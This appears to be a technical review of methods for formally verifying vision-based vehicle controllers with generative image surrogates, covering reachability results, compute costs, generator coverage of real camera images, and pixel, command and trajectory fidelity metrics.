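**Backward analysis** starts from the collision and works out which earlier states could lead to it. The program follows the car forwards for part of the run, then checks whether the states it has reached overlap with these. If they do not, it can stop there instead of following the car to a standstill. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs about 20 m to stop with a command of zero. Once the forward analysis shows that the car is slower than 10 m/s and more than 20 m away, later images cannot affect whether it collides.

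| Result | Grey images, GAN | Colour images, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by optimisation and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total verified | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure decided every cell in the grey benchmark. Backward analysis decided the most, including all 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved safe. Symbolic analysis decided only three, and Akinwande and colleagues have not determined why it helped so little.

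The colour results are for a controller that uses a convolutional perception network instead of the benchmark's attention network, which is harder to verify. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 were still awaiting analysis.

About 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a start from which even full braking cannot prevent a collision, and about 3,800 are safe without any braking command. The controller's response to images can therefore change the result in only about 2,900 cells. On the grey benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues proved roughly 2,750 of these safe and found crashes in roughly 150. On the colour benchmark, they have so far proved at least 900 of them safe. These results about perception are much stronger than those of the earlier analysis, although the grey ones still cover only the generator's very narrow latent box.

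### Computing costs

Akinwande and colleagues used 1,043 GPU-hours on the grey benchmark. They decided more than 80 per cent of the cells in 160 hours and used the other 880 or so on the rest. The cells that Cai and colleagues had already verified took less than 10 hours. Akinwande and colleagues expect the colour benchmark to need about 3,600 hours in total if it follows the same pattern.

For comparison, they quote 374 GPU-hours for the earlier three-step analysis of the grey benchmark at 20 Hz. But Cai and colleagues give that figure in their appendix for the easier 10 Hz controller, and the machines differed, so the two compute times are not directly comparable. Three-step analysis of the colour benchmark with attention took Cai and colleagues 3,609 hours at 10 Hz, and it proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8 per cent inconclusive.

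All these systems have only two state variables. Adding a third, divided into 100 intervals, would increase the number of cells from 10,000 to a million. At the grey benchmark's average of about six GPU-minutes per cell, a million cells would take around 100,000 GPU-hours, even if each cell were no harder to analyse.

### Replaying a failure

A falsified cell contains at least one starting state from which some sequence of generated images leads to a crash, though other starting states in the cell may be safe. Akinwande and colleagues mark the whole cell as unsafe so that the verified region cannot include a failing state. They also recompute each crash with higher numerical precision to guard against rounding errors, but the crash may still depend on an image that no camera would take.

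Engineers can check this by replaying the run in the simulator that supplied the training images, starting the car in the same state and giving the controller rendered images instead of generated ones. For the colour model, they can set the sun to the altitude given by the latent variable. The grey generator's latent variables have no physical meaning, so engineers would have to try a range of lighting and weather conditions or look for rendered images that resemble the generated ones.

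If the car crashes again, the failure does not depend on the generator. If it stops in time, comparing the two runs can show where the commands first differed. The generated image at that step may contain an artefact, or the sun may have moved impossibly far between two steps. Even after one successful stop, the car may still crash under slightly different conditions, so the replay is worth repeating from nearby starts, both with the environment held fixed and with it changing.

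Engineers can first test a real vehicle while it is parked, by recording images at the distances from the failed run and comparing the network's distance estimates with the true values. If the estimates show the same error, they can drive the vehicle towards a soft dummy obstacle on a closed track, with an independent emergency brake. These tests are unnecessary if the failed run started within the full-braking distance, because the vehicle could not have stopped in time even with correct estimates.

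Akinwande and colleagues cite *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward et al., 2026), a study of two-armed robots, as evidence that failures found in learned models can transfer to real machines. A braking failure would still need to be replayed separately, because the robots, tasks and models differ.

### How much of the looseness comes from vision

Loose bounds on the generator and controller can make reachable sets too wide, and so can the way the analysis handles the dynamics. Geng and colleagues separated the two causes in their four benchmarks by computing three versions of each reachable tube over 20 time steps.

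They estimated the true tube from 4,096 simulated runs. For the second version, they took the range of commands from a dense grid of samples but kept the usual method for the dynamics, so nearly all the extra width came from the dynamics. The third was the full analysis, with a verifier bounding the commands. If *W* is the average width of a tube, the share of the excess width due to vision is

η = (W_full − W_dynamics) / (W_full − W_true)

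For example, if the widths are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0, vision accounts for 0.8 of the excess width of 1.0, or 80 per cent.

On average, the vision part caused 67 per cent of the excess in CartPole, 71 per cent in Pendulum, 75 per cent in MountainCar and 78 per cent in the braking system. The share rose with the size of the starting box, from 36–62 per cent for boxes that spanned 1 per cent of the starting range in each dimension to 83–96 per cent for boxes that spanned 10 per cent. A larger box contains more varied images, which makes the linear bounds on the networks looser.

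These figures come from a generator without latent variables. Adding a wide latent box would probably increase the share due to vision, because the images would vary even at a single state. The sampled tubes may also miss some extreme runs, so the percentages are estimates.

Better bounds on the networks are therefore worth some extra computation, but how much depends on the system. Geng and colleagues ran interval arithmetic, the backward method (called backward CROWN) and their mixed method on the same ten starting boxes per benchmark, along with StarV, which uses approximate star sets. The table gives the average width of the computed range for the safety margin and the time per box:

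| Method | CartPole: width | CartPole: time | Braking: width | Braking: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.695 | 0.07 s | 1.960 | 0.13 s |
| Mixed method | 0.013 | 0.81 s | 0.624 | 1.85 s |
| Backward CROWN | 0.010 | 53 s | 0.231 | 98 s |
| StarV | 0.010 | 894 s | 0.205 | 149 s |

In CartPole, the two slow methods gained little over the mixed one. In the braking system, they narrowed the range to about a third.

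A fast method cannot always make up for loose bounds by analysing more cells. When Geng and colleagues repeatedly divided the four-dimensional CartPole starting set for 800 seconds, interval arithmetic completed more than 130,000 calculations without deciding any part of the set, while the mixed method decided 73 per cent of it with about 14,500.

### Choosing where to split a cell

Halving a cell along every dimension produces four pieces in a two-dimensional system and 16 in a four-dimensional one. Geng and colleagues save computation by cutting along one dimension at a time, chosen according to why the cell is undecided.

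A mixed cell contains both successful and failing starts, so no single verdict is correct for all of it. A loose cell contains only one kind, but the bounds are too wide to prove it. To tell them apart, Geng and colleagues run 1,000 simulations and fit a statistical model that predicts the safety margin for any starting state. If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, they treat the cell as mixed and split it along the dimension where the prediction varies most.

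They treat every other undecided cell as loose and apply a rule called action-guided splitting. For each dimension *d*, the program imagines cutting the cell in half and simulates one run from the centre of each half. It then adds up the differences between the commands in the two runs:

S_d = Σₜ | uₜ⁽¹⁾ − uₜ⁽²⁾ |

The program cuts along the dimension with the largest score. A high score means the two halves lead to different commands, so separating them should narrow the range of commands in each.

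The sum covers the whole run because some quantities affect only later images. For instance, a single CartPole image does not show the cart's speed, but that speed determines where the cart will be in the following images. A rule based only on the current command would never split along the speed dimension.

In the four-dimensional CartPole benchmark, action-guided splitting left 8 per cent of the starting set undecided after 800 seconds. Always cutting the widest dimension left 18 per cent, and cutting every dimension left 22 per cent. A rule based on how strongly the current command responds to each dimension left 86 per cent. In the two-dimensional benchmarks, where there are fewer dimensions to choose from, action-guided splitting performed about as well as the best other rule.

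The four-dimensional braking benchmark was harder, although its starting set covers only distances of 6 to 8 m and speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s. Action-guided splitting left 56 per cent of this set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 61 per cent for the next best rule.

The simulations and the statistical model determine only which cells the program analyses and where it cuts them. Each verdict comes from the verifier's bounds, so the simulations and the model cannot make it wrong. A poor prediction wastes time and leaves more cells undecided.

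## Coverage and bias: which real images the generator misses

A safety proof for the surrogate system also holds for the real vehicle if every camera image is close enough to one that the generator can produce and the analysis allows for the remaining difference.

### The condition for carrying a proof over

Ma and colleagues express the first requirement as a formula, which they call Assumption 1:

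sup over s, ω of ( inf over z in Z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ) ≤ ε

"Inf" can be read as the smallest value and "sup" as the largest. For each state and environment, the camera's image must be within *ε* of the closest image the generator can produce by varying the latent values. The best latent values may differ each time and do not need to be known.

The second requirement is that the analysis gives the controller every image within *ε* of a generated one, as well as the generated images themselves. This leads to a wider series of reachable sets:

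Q₀ = R₀

Qₖ₊₁ = { f(s, π(o)) : s in Qₖ, and ‖o − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε for some z in Z }

Ma and colleagues prove by induction that the real reachable set *R*ₖ lies inside *Q*ₖ at every step. The two sets are equal at the start. If *R*ₖ lies inside *Q*ₖ, then any state *s′* that the real vehicle can reach at step *k* + 1 comes from a state *s* that is in both sets. At *s*, the camera took an image *o* and the controller responded to it, so *s′* = *f*(*s*, *π*(*o*)). By Assumption 1, some generated image *g*(*s*, *z*) is within *ε* of *o*, so *s′* is in *Q*ₖ₊₁. Therefore, if none of the sets *Q*ₖ contains an unsafe state, the real vehicle cannot reach one.

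The latent values in the assumption have to come from the box that the verifier used. For the braking generator, this box runs from −0.01 to 0.01, so a good match elsewhere in the latent space doesn't count. The argument also assumes that the latent values can change at every step. If an analysis keeps them fixed during a run, a single *z* has to match every image in that run, which is a much stronger assumption.

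A large *ε* makes the assumption easier to satisfy but the proof harder, because the proof must also cover every image whose pixels all lie within *ε* of a generated image's. Julian and colleagues steered the simulated aircraft off the taxiway with changes of 0.028 per pixel, so a proof that allows changes of that size would probably fail for the same controller. The generator would then have to match every pixel of every camera image to within less than 3 per cent of the brightness range.

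### Has anyone measured ε?

Nobody appears to have published a closed-loop proof that both measures *ε* and widens the images by it.

Ma and colleagues came closest to measuring how well a generator covers real images. They tested coverage on images kept out of training in four settings: aircraft taxiing, simulated lane following, lane following in a model town, and a drone avoiding an obstacle in the simulator AirSim. For each image, they used a gradient-based search to look for the latent values that gave the smallest mean squared pixel error. The average error fell rapidly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. Such a search can miss the best latent values, so the true minimum error for each image may be smaller than the one they found.

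The limit *ε* applies to the largest distance, but Ma and colleagues report averages. If one image in a thousand had a squared error of 0.1 and the others matched perfectly, the average would be only 0.0001. Ma and colleagues give no value for *ε* and do not mention any widening in their account of the verification. Without widening, the theorem applies only if *ε* is zero, which would require the generator to reproduce every camera image exactly.

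Adding latent variables does not fully solve the problem either. A generator with one latent variable per pixel could match any image, but the controller would then have to respond safely to every possible image. A small distance between real and generated images is useful only if the verifier can still complete a proof over the latent box used to measure that distance.

Katz and colleagues suggested that future work combine the generator's variation with pixel noise, which would widen the set of images covered. A verifier could treat the noise in each pixel as an extra input with a narrow range. For taxiing, this would add 128 inputs to the existing four.

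Published figures give a rough lower limit on *ε* for the grey braking generator. Akinwande and colleagues compared 2,487 frames from their own CARLA drives with images generated from the centre of the latent box, and found a root mean square pixel error of 0.186, so at least one pixel in one frame must be wrong by 0.186 or more. If the narrow latent box changes each pixel by at most 0.008, as in the earlier illustration, no image in the box can reduce that pixel's error below about 0.178, or 45 of 256 grey levels. Widening every pixel's range by this much would almost certainly make a useful proof impossible. The generator's training images are unpublished and may show a different scene or different light, which could account for part of the error. In that case, the proofs would apply only to the original conditions.

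### The recall metric for the taxiing generators

Katz and colleagues were aware that their guarantees depend on the range of images the generator can produce, and proposed a way to measure it. For each training image *o*ᵢ, recorded at state *s*ᵢ, they computed the distance to the closest image that the generator can produce at that state:

dᵢ = min over z in Z of ‖oᵢ − g(sᵢ, z)‖₂

They solved this problem with a neural network verifier, which can find the true minimum to within a chosen tolerance. Recall at distance *r* is the share of training images with *d*ᵢ ≤ *r*. The curve of recall against *r* rises from 0 to 1, and it rises at smaller distances for a better generator.

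Katz and colleagues plotted this curve for both of their small networks. It climbed sooner for the distilled network than for the adversarially trained one, which had suffered mode collapse. The distilled network's worst match was near the limit of the state space and had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The adversarially trained network's worst match lacked large parts of a centreline dash.

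The distance alone does not distinguish these kinds of error. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, and so does changing all 128 pixels by 0.09. If a dash covers three pixels and is 0.4 brighter than the tarmac, an image without the dash is 0.69 away from the original. An image in which every pixel is wrong by 0.06 is about equally far away, but the controller may respond quite differently to the two images.

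A more basic limitation is that Katz and colleagues calculated both curves from the training images. A generator that memorised those 10,000 images and produced nonsense at every other state would have perfect recall at any distance, but a proof based on it would be worthless. The metric measures coverage of the camera's images only if the training set is representative and the generator performs equally well on new images.

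Held-out images can reveal memorisation, but if they come from the same stretch of runway in the same light as the training images, they provide no evidence about whether the generator covers rain or another airport. Akinwande and colleagues held out 1,002 of the taxiing images but compared each with only one generated image, so their test does not measure coverage.

### Coverage metrics based on samples

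Large image generators have too many latent variables for an exact search, so researchers usually compare a sample of real images with a sample of generated ones. *Camera Trajectory Generation* (2025), a survey, describes a coverage metric that Naeem and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each real image is the centre of a sphere whose radius is the distance to its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. The image is covered if at least one generated image lies inside the sphere, and coverage is the share of real images that are covered.

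An older recall metric draws the spheres around the generated images instead. It can overstate coverage when a generator loses variety. Suppose the generated images lie 1 unit apart and each sphere reaches to the nearest neighbour. A real image 2 units from the nearest generated image is outside every sphere. If two of every three generated images disappear, the spheres grow to a radius of 3, and the same real image may count as covered.

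*M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generators of radiology images, found this effect when it removed up to 80 per cent of the modes, or kinds of image, from a generated set and measured both metrics using features from 12 different layers of an image-analysis network. For all 12 layers, recall rose when it should have fallen, while coverage, whose spheres are fixed by the real images, fell as it should. The metric of Katz and colleagues avoids the problem by using the same distance *r* for every generator.

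*CADMA* (2026) argues that metrics based only on distance can overestimate how much of the real distribution a generator reproduces, for example when the generator produces some kinds of image too rarely. A worst-case proof doesn't require the generator to match how often each kind of image occurs, because one generated image is enough to cover any number of real images close to it.

There is little comparable evidence for the generators used to test vehicles. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that GANs often produce too little variety and may turn different inputs into the same image, but it does not measure how many real conditions are missing. The average errors that Ma and colleagues report seem to be the closest thing to a coverage measurement for a generator in a vehicle safety proof.

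### What 2,487 covered images would establish

No result shows that each of the 2,487 held-out braking frames has a generated image within *ε* of it, but it is useful to know how much such a result would establish.

If a share *q* of all images had no match, then *n* independent images would all have one with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper limit on *q* at 95 per cent confidence:

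q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 2,487 images, the limit is 0.12 per cent. A braking run can last 238 steps, and the proof does not apply to a run if even one of its images has no match. The probability that a run contains such an image is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step, or 238 × 0.12 per cent ≈ 29 per cent.

Even this weak result depends on the images being independent, which they are not. Akinwande and colleagues recorded them during 50 drives, with one image every 0.05 seconds and the same sun altitude throughout each drive. If the generator cannot reproduce a low sun, it will probably fail on most images from a drive with a low sun. The independent observations are therefore the drives, and with *n* = 50 the formula gives a limit of 5.8 per cent on the share of drives that contain an image without a match.

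The limit per drive, 5.8 per cent, is lower than 29 per cent mainly because the recorded drives are short. They contain 50 images on average, and 0.12 per cent per step adds up to 6 per cent over 50 steps. The limit therefore applies to drives like the recorded ones, not to drives that all last 238 steps.

It also depends on several other assumptions:

- Future drives come from the same distribution as the 50 held-out ones, including the same simulated town and the same range of sun altitudes.
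- The drives are independent. Akinwande and colleagues deliberately spread them over the ranges of starting states and sun altitudes, so the formula is only approximate.
- The test uses a generator, latent box and *ε* that nobody chose or adjusted with the help of the held-out images.
- The car visits similar states when it relies on its camera. During the recordings, the controller received the true distance.

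The limit describes how often the proof might not apply, not how often the car will crash. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent of drives would take about 3,000 drives in which every image has a match, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million. If one of the 50 drives contained an image without a match, the limit would rise from 5.8 to 9.1 per cent. No finite test can establish Assumption 1, because it allows no exceptions.

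### Coverage and frequency

A generator that can produce every kind of image may still produce some kinds far too often. This frequency bias affects probability estimates but not worst-case proofs.

Suppose the taxiing network makes a serious error in 1 per cent of views that show a centreline dash and in 10 per cent of views that show a gap. If the real camera records both views equally often, the overall error rate is 5.5 per cent. If the generator shows a dash 95 per cent of the time, a simulation that draws random latent values will give a rate of 1.45 per cent. The proof is the same whether the generator shows dashes 50 or 95 per cent of the time, because the verifier covers every latent value in the box, however rarely a random draw would select it.

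The failure probability in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* depends directly on the mix of images in its data. According to the paper, worst-case models of perception sometimes come with only a probabilistic guarantee that they are correct, which doesn't translate into a probability that the whole system is safe.

A missing kind of image is more serious because it distorts both types of result, usually making them too favourable, since the controller never has to handle those images. Unrealistic extra images make the result of a proof too unfavourable, as in the cGAN benchmarks of Geng and colleagues.

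### One runway and one simulator

Katz and colleagues used taxiing images from a 200 m stretch of one runway and left other times of day and weather conditions to future work. The generator therefore had no examples of wet tarmac or of the markings at another airport. The safety result is too favourable for an aircraft that will encounter these conditions.

Results for a lane detector on real roads show how large this effect can be. *HG-Lane* (2026) tested a detector trained on CULane, a collection of road photographs, on 200 new real images for each of five conditions. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed lanes and false detections and has a maximum of 100, was 74.8 in rain but only 22.5 at night and 20.8 at dusk. A test set with rain as its only difficult condition would have made the detector look much better than it was. Training on the same amount of data from HG-Lane, which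 generates road scenes in bad weather and poor light, raised the scores to 60.0 at night and 69.3 at dusk.

The simulator introduces a further bias. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) notes that CARLA's images tend to look unrealistic, and uses a diffusion model to make them more like photographs. A simulator may leave out glare, lens dirt or roadside clutter, which makes a result too favourable if the controller has difficulty with them. The result could instead be too harsh for a controller trained on real photographs, because it may respond badly to artificial textures it would never encounter on a road.

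Other verification methods have the same difficulty. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) states that using its method in the real world would require additional guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) bounds the error in the estimated state instead of modelling images, and also leaves transfer from simulation to a deployed system for future work.

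### Sampling the states and conditions

Katz and colleagues sampled positions and headings uniformly, which suits a worst-case proof because the proof must also cover unusual states. But only about 300 of the 10,000 images show the runway from within 2 m of the centreline and 5 degrees of its direction, where a well-controlled aircraft spends most of its time. If the generator is inaccurate there because it had too few examples, the proof could be too favourable or too harsh. A failure rate averaged over uniformly sampled states would usually be too harsh, because it overweights aircraft near the runway's edge and pointing outwards.

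In the braking data of Akinwande and colleagues, the drives started at least 5 m from the obstacle and at speeds of at least 2 m/s, whereas the verification grid extends down to zero distance and zero speed. As the car slowed, it passed through some of the closer and slower states, but probably not all of them. In regions without data, the generator has to extrapolate, and the direction of its error is unknown.

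Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, describe a similar problem in driving simulators based on video models. These models learn from recordings of human drivers, so their predictions are unreliable when a controller under test chooses actions that the drivers rarely or never took. Oefinger and colleagues propose that developers declare a training envelope, meaning the range of conditions in the training data, and that the simulator detect and refuse anything outside it. They add that no detection method yet works reliably across different kinds of robot. For a generator that takes only the state and latent variables, developers can easily check whether a state lies within the sampled range, but it is harder to check whether the current lighting does.

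The choice of conditions can also make a result too pessimistic. Akinwande and colleagues varied the sun's altitude from 0 to 90 degrees, but at a latitude of 40 degrees the sun never rises above about 73. A proof over the full range has to cover nearly 17 degrees of altitude that never occur there. A probability estimate that draws altitudes uniformly from the full range would also be wrong, because it would place the sun at those impossible altitudes in almost a fifth of drives.

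### Wrong state labels

Each training image has a label that gives the vehicle's state when the camera took it. In a simulator this label is exact, but on a real vehicle it comes from other sensors or from a person. Ma and colleagues, for example, labelled 400 images from the model town by hand. When the label comes from a distance sensor, a delay of 0.05 seconds between the camera and the sensor shifts it by 1 m at 20 m/s.

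A constant error in the position labels can make a proof far too favourable. Suppose every label for the taxiing aircraft is 0.5 m too far to the right, and both the generator and the perception network learned from these labels. When the surrogate system is at a given position, the generator produces a view from 0.5 m further left. The network has learned to assign that view the surrogate's position, so its estimate appears perfect. The two errors cancel in the surrogate, but on the runway only the network's error remains, and the aircraft settles 0.5 m to the left of the centreline, as in the earlier example of a constant error.

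If the generator alone learned from the wrong labels, the surrogate aircraft settles 0.5 m to the right of the centreline, while the real one settles on it. The proof is then too pessimistic near the right edge of the runway and too optimistic near the left edge. Random label errors instead mix views from neighbouring positions, so the generator tends to produce too wide a range of images at each state, which usually makes the proof too pessimistic.

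A check that uses the generator's training labels cannot reveal a constant error in them. In the competition test of braking generators that Ladner and colleagues describe, the generator and the discriminator train together, so a shared 1 m error in the labels would not change the result. Measuring the distance independently in a few images would reveal the error.

### Reduced image size

The controller receives 8×16-pixel images during operation, so shrinking the taxiing images to that size is part of the camera map and does not in itself introduce bias. The shrinking also makes coverage easier, because it removes many differences between the original images.

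The shrinking step that preserves thin painted lines also preserves bright scratches and reflections, so the proof is too favourable if the simulator leaves these out. If engineers verified a controller on shrunken images but deployed it with more detailed ones, they would in effect have verified a different controller, and the proof could be too favourable or too pessimistic.

### Rare conditions

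A generator can also miss conditions that are in its training data. Suppose one in a hundred real images at some state shows a long shadow and the generator never produces one. The other views are then slightly more common among generated images than real ones, so a perfectly trained discriminator scores them 0.4975 instead of 0.5, compared with one third in the earlier example of mode collapse. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct the omission, and the resulting proof is too favourable.

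Training without a discriminator does not solve this problem unless the shadow has its own latent variable. A model that must produce a single image for each state minimises average absolute error by giving each pixel its median value, which leaves out a shadow that appears in only 1 per cent of images. If it minimises squared error instead, it gives each pixel its mean value, and the shadow appears at only 1 per cent of its real strength. Average test errors hardly reveal the missing or faint shadow, because 99 per cent of the test images have no shadow.

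Engineers can record more examples of the rare condition or report the nearest-image distance separately for each condition. Generated data may also help where recordings are scarce. *RealWeather* (2026) uses a driving world model to change the weather in existing videos. It produced night scenes, although night was not among its training conditions, and dense snowfall with large puddles. The only evidence for these cases is example images, which do not show how much of the real variation in snow or darkness the model can reproduce. A perception surrogate trained on such images could inherit any gaps in them, and testing for those gaps would still require real images of snow and darkness.

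## Fidelity: whether the controller reacts to generated images as to real ones

A visual difference between a generated image and the real one matters only if it changes the controller's command, and a small difference may do so even when a large one does not. Coverage measures based on pixel distances cannot identify which differences change the command, so some researchers also compare the controller's commands and the vehicle's path.

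### Pixels, commands and paths

Suppose the camera records the image *o* at state *s*, and the generator produces *g*(*s*, *z*) for the same state. For images with *N* pixels, the usual pixel error is the root mean square error (RMSE):

pixel error = √( (1/N) Σ (gᵢ(s, z) − oᵢ)² )

The action error is the difference between the controller's two commands:

action error = | π(g(s, z)) − π(o) |

For the trajectory error, the vehicle starts twice from the same state. It follows the states *s*ₜ when the controller receives camera images and *ŝ*ₜ when it receives generated ones:

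trajectory error = max over t of ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖

Researchers can compute the first two from recorded images. To measure the trajectory error, they must let the controller steer or brake in response to real images, which is expensive and may be dangerous on an actual vehicle.

Consider a 32×32 image from a camera with a 90-degree field of view. A car that is 1.8 m wide and 14 m ahead appears about two pixels wide. Suppose it fills four pixels, each 0.5 darker than the road on a scale from 0 to 1, and the generator leaves it out. The RMSE is only

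√(4 × 0.5² / 1,024) = 0.03

but the controller now receives a picture of an empty road and may not brake.

If the generator instead makes every pixel 0.1 too bright, the RMSE is 0.1, three times as large. A controller that finds the car by its contrast with the road would issue the same command as before.

When a controller acts on estimates, errors in those estimates can also cancel each other. Under the taxiing control law, if a generated image moves the position estimate 0.5 m outwards and turns the heading estimate 0.84 degrees inwards, the steering angle does not change. If both estimates move outwards by the same amounts, the steering angle changes by 0.74 degrees.

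### State estimates and taxi paths

Before they began their proofs, Katz and colleagues ran the taxiing controller's perception network on samples of real and generated images and plotted its estimates of position and heading against the true values. The estimates followed the true values in both cases, with noise that looked similar.

They then simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions, once with images from the flight simulator and once with generated images. The two sets of paths also looked similar. In every run the aircraft stayed on the runway and ended up near the centre.

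Katz and colleagues judged both comparisons by eye and give no error figures. The network's errors could also have similar noise overall without its responses being similar at each state. Suppose that on real images the network estimates 3.5 m when the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline and 4.5 m when it is 5 m away, but on generated images it estimates 2.5 m and 5.5 m. The overall spread of errors would be identical, but at both positions the steering would differ from that on real images.

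However, a generator with latent variables can't be expected to give an exact match for every image. If the recorded image shows a centreline dash and the generated one shows a gap, both may be correct for that state, and the network may respond differently to them. A fair comparison would group the images by state and check whether recorded and generated images produce a similar range of estimates within each group.

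The taxi paths provide evidence about the closed loop, but many errors do not show up in them because an aircraft that steers slightly wrong after one image can correct its course after the next. Two controllers with noticeably different commands may therefore produce almost the same path. The nine paths also quickly approach the centreline, so they provide little evidence about images taken near the runway's edge with the nose pointing outwards, where one poor command matters most.

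### Pixel scores for GANs and world models

Akinwande and colleagues published the most direct comparison of pixel errors. They took recorded images that their world models had not been trained on and had each surrogate generate an image for the same state. They scored the generated images by RMSE, where lower is better, and by structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 is a perfect match.

| Images | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
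|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
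| Braking, colour | Self-attention GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The world models score better on all three sets of images, and they use far fewer parameters in the braking benchmarks. It is harder to tell how much of this advantage comes from modeling the camera better.

Squared pixel error can be lower for a decoder that averages the possible images than for one that reproduces their variation. Suppose a pixel is 0.8 in half of the real images at some state, because a dash is visible, and 0.4 in the other half. A decoder that always produces 0.6 has a squared error of 0.04, or an RMSE of 0.20. A perfect generator produces 0.8 half the time and 0.4 half the time, independently of which view the camera recorded. Its squared error is 0 when the views agree and 0.16 when they differ, which gives an average of 0.08 and an RMSE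 of 0.28. Fixing its latent variables at a value that always shows the dash gives the same RMSE.

The perfect generator therefore scores 41 per cent worse than a blurred image that the camera never records. The distilled taxiing GAN's RMSE is 27 per cent higher than the largest world model's, a difference that this effect alone could explain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because some pixel error has other causes and the world models were trained on absolute differences and SSIM instead of squared error. But one cannot tell from the scores which surrogate is closer to the camera when a state has several possible images.

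The SSIM scores have a related weakness, because the world models' training loss includes SSIM and the GANs' does not. The improvement on the grey braking images, from 0.449 to 0.713, may partly reflect this difference in training loss.

Another difference in the colour comparison is that the world model received the sun's altitude for each recorded image, whereas the GAN's latent variables stayed at the centre of their range. The world model could therefore reproduce a dark image as dark, while the GAN had to use the same latent values for dawn and noon. The world model's RMSE was 38 per cent lower than the GAN's on the colour images, but 10 per cent lower on the grey images, where neither surrogate received the altitude. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, but this suggests that much of the larger gap comes from knowing the altitude. Fixing the world model's sun at 45 degrees and scoring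 it again would test this.

The world models were also trained on drives in the same CARLA town as the test images. The GANs' training images are unpublished and may show a different scene. If so, the GANs would score worse for correctly reproducing the scene they were trained on. Akinwande and colleagues observe that the GANs match the average brightness of the test scene but lose its structure, which would also be expected if they had been trained on a different scene.

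The taxiing comparison is cleaner because all the images come from the same runway. Akinwande and colleagues retrained the convolutional GAN on the same images they used for their world models. The distilled GAN scored worse than the smallest world model, even though the generator it was distilled from had been trained on the test images.

None of these scores is sensitive to the missing car in the earlier example. If the colour world model left out the car's four pixels, its RMSE would rise only from 0.118 to about 0.122. SSIM is somewhat more sensitive because it compares the images in 7×7-pixel windows, but only 64 of the 676 windows would contain any part of the car.

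Akinwande and colleagues also ran the perception networks on the recorded and generated images and plotted the estimates against the true state. This is closer to measuring the action error, but the plots show only the median and the middle half of the estimates, so they leave out the largest errors, which are the most likely to cause a crash.

### Weighting the pixels that matter to the controller

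Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis of End-to-End Vision-based Control*, include the controller in the training of the image model. They argue that a handful of state variables cannot determine thousands of pixels accurately, and that most of these pixels are background that the controller ignores. They conclude that the decoder should use its limited capacity on the pixels that matter to the controller. This version of their work measures which pixels those are, while another version gives dark pixels more weight.

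The method slides a small square patch across a recorded image *o*. At each position *q*, it replaces the pixels under the patch with those of a fixed reference image and records how far the command moves:

d_q = | π(o with patch q replaced) − π(o) |

Each pixel *i* then receives the average score *Hᵢ* of all the patches that cover it. The program rescales these averages to run from 0 to 1 within each image and turns them into weights:

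ψᵢ = (Hᵢ − min H) / (max H − min H)

wᵢ = w_low + (w_high − w_low) ψᵢ

The map of *ψ* values is called a saliency map. In the loss, each weight multiplies the squared error of its pixel, as the dark-pixel weights did.

Suppose that covering the obstacle changes the braking command from 0.8 to 0.3, while covering a piece of sky barely changes it. The obstacle's pixels then get the highest weight and the sky's pixels get the lowest. If these weights are 10 and 1, an error of 0.1 in an obstacle pixel counts as much as an error of 0.32 in a sky pixel.

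Saliency maps can miss pixels that matter. If the controller can recognise a car from either rear light, covering one at a time changes nothing, so both may get a low weight. Rescaling the weights separately for each image can also exaggerate pixels that barely matter, because the pixel with the largest effect gets full weight even if that effect is tiny.

Another problem is that the map describes the real image, not the generated one. Covering an empty patch of sky in the real image does not change the command, so errors there count for little. But if the decoder draws a dark smudge in that patch, the controller may mistake it for an obstacle.

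### Matching the command

The second term in the loss, λ ‖π(g(s)) − π(o)‖², can catch such a smudge because it directly compares the controller's commands for the generated and recorded images. Geng and colleagues call it the control-consistency loss. It penalizes any difference between the two commands, even where the controller's response to the real image is a mistake. If the controller fails to brake for a real image, it should also fail to brake for the generated one, because otherwise the proof would not cover the failure.

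The weight *λ* sets how much pixel accuracy the model can lose to correct the command. If every pixel weight is 1, correcting a command error of *e* lowers the total loss as long as the mean squared pixel error rises by less than *λe*². For an image that starts with no pixel error, the limit is an RMSE of √*λ* × *e*. The version with dark-pixel weights uses *λ* = 0.001, so for a command error of 0.25 the limit is 0.008, or about two of 256 grey levels. With *λ* = 1, the limit for the same command error is 0.25, which is enough to make the scene unrecognisable.

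Geng and colleagues tried a range of values for *λ* and warn that at high values the model fits the controller rather than the camera. A 96×96 image has 9,216 pixels and the command is a single number, so a vast number of images produce the correct command, and most of them look nothing like the scene. When *λ* is very large, the loss is almost the same for these images as for the real one.

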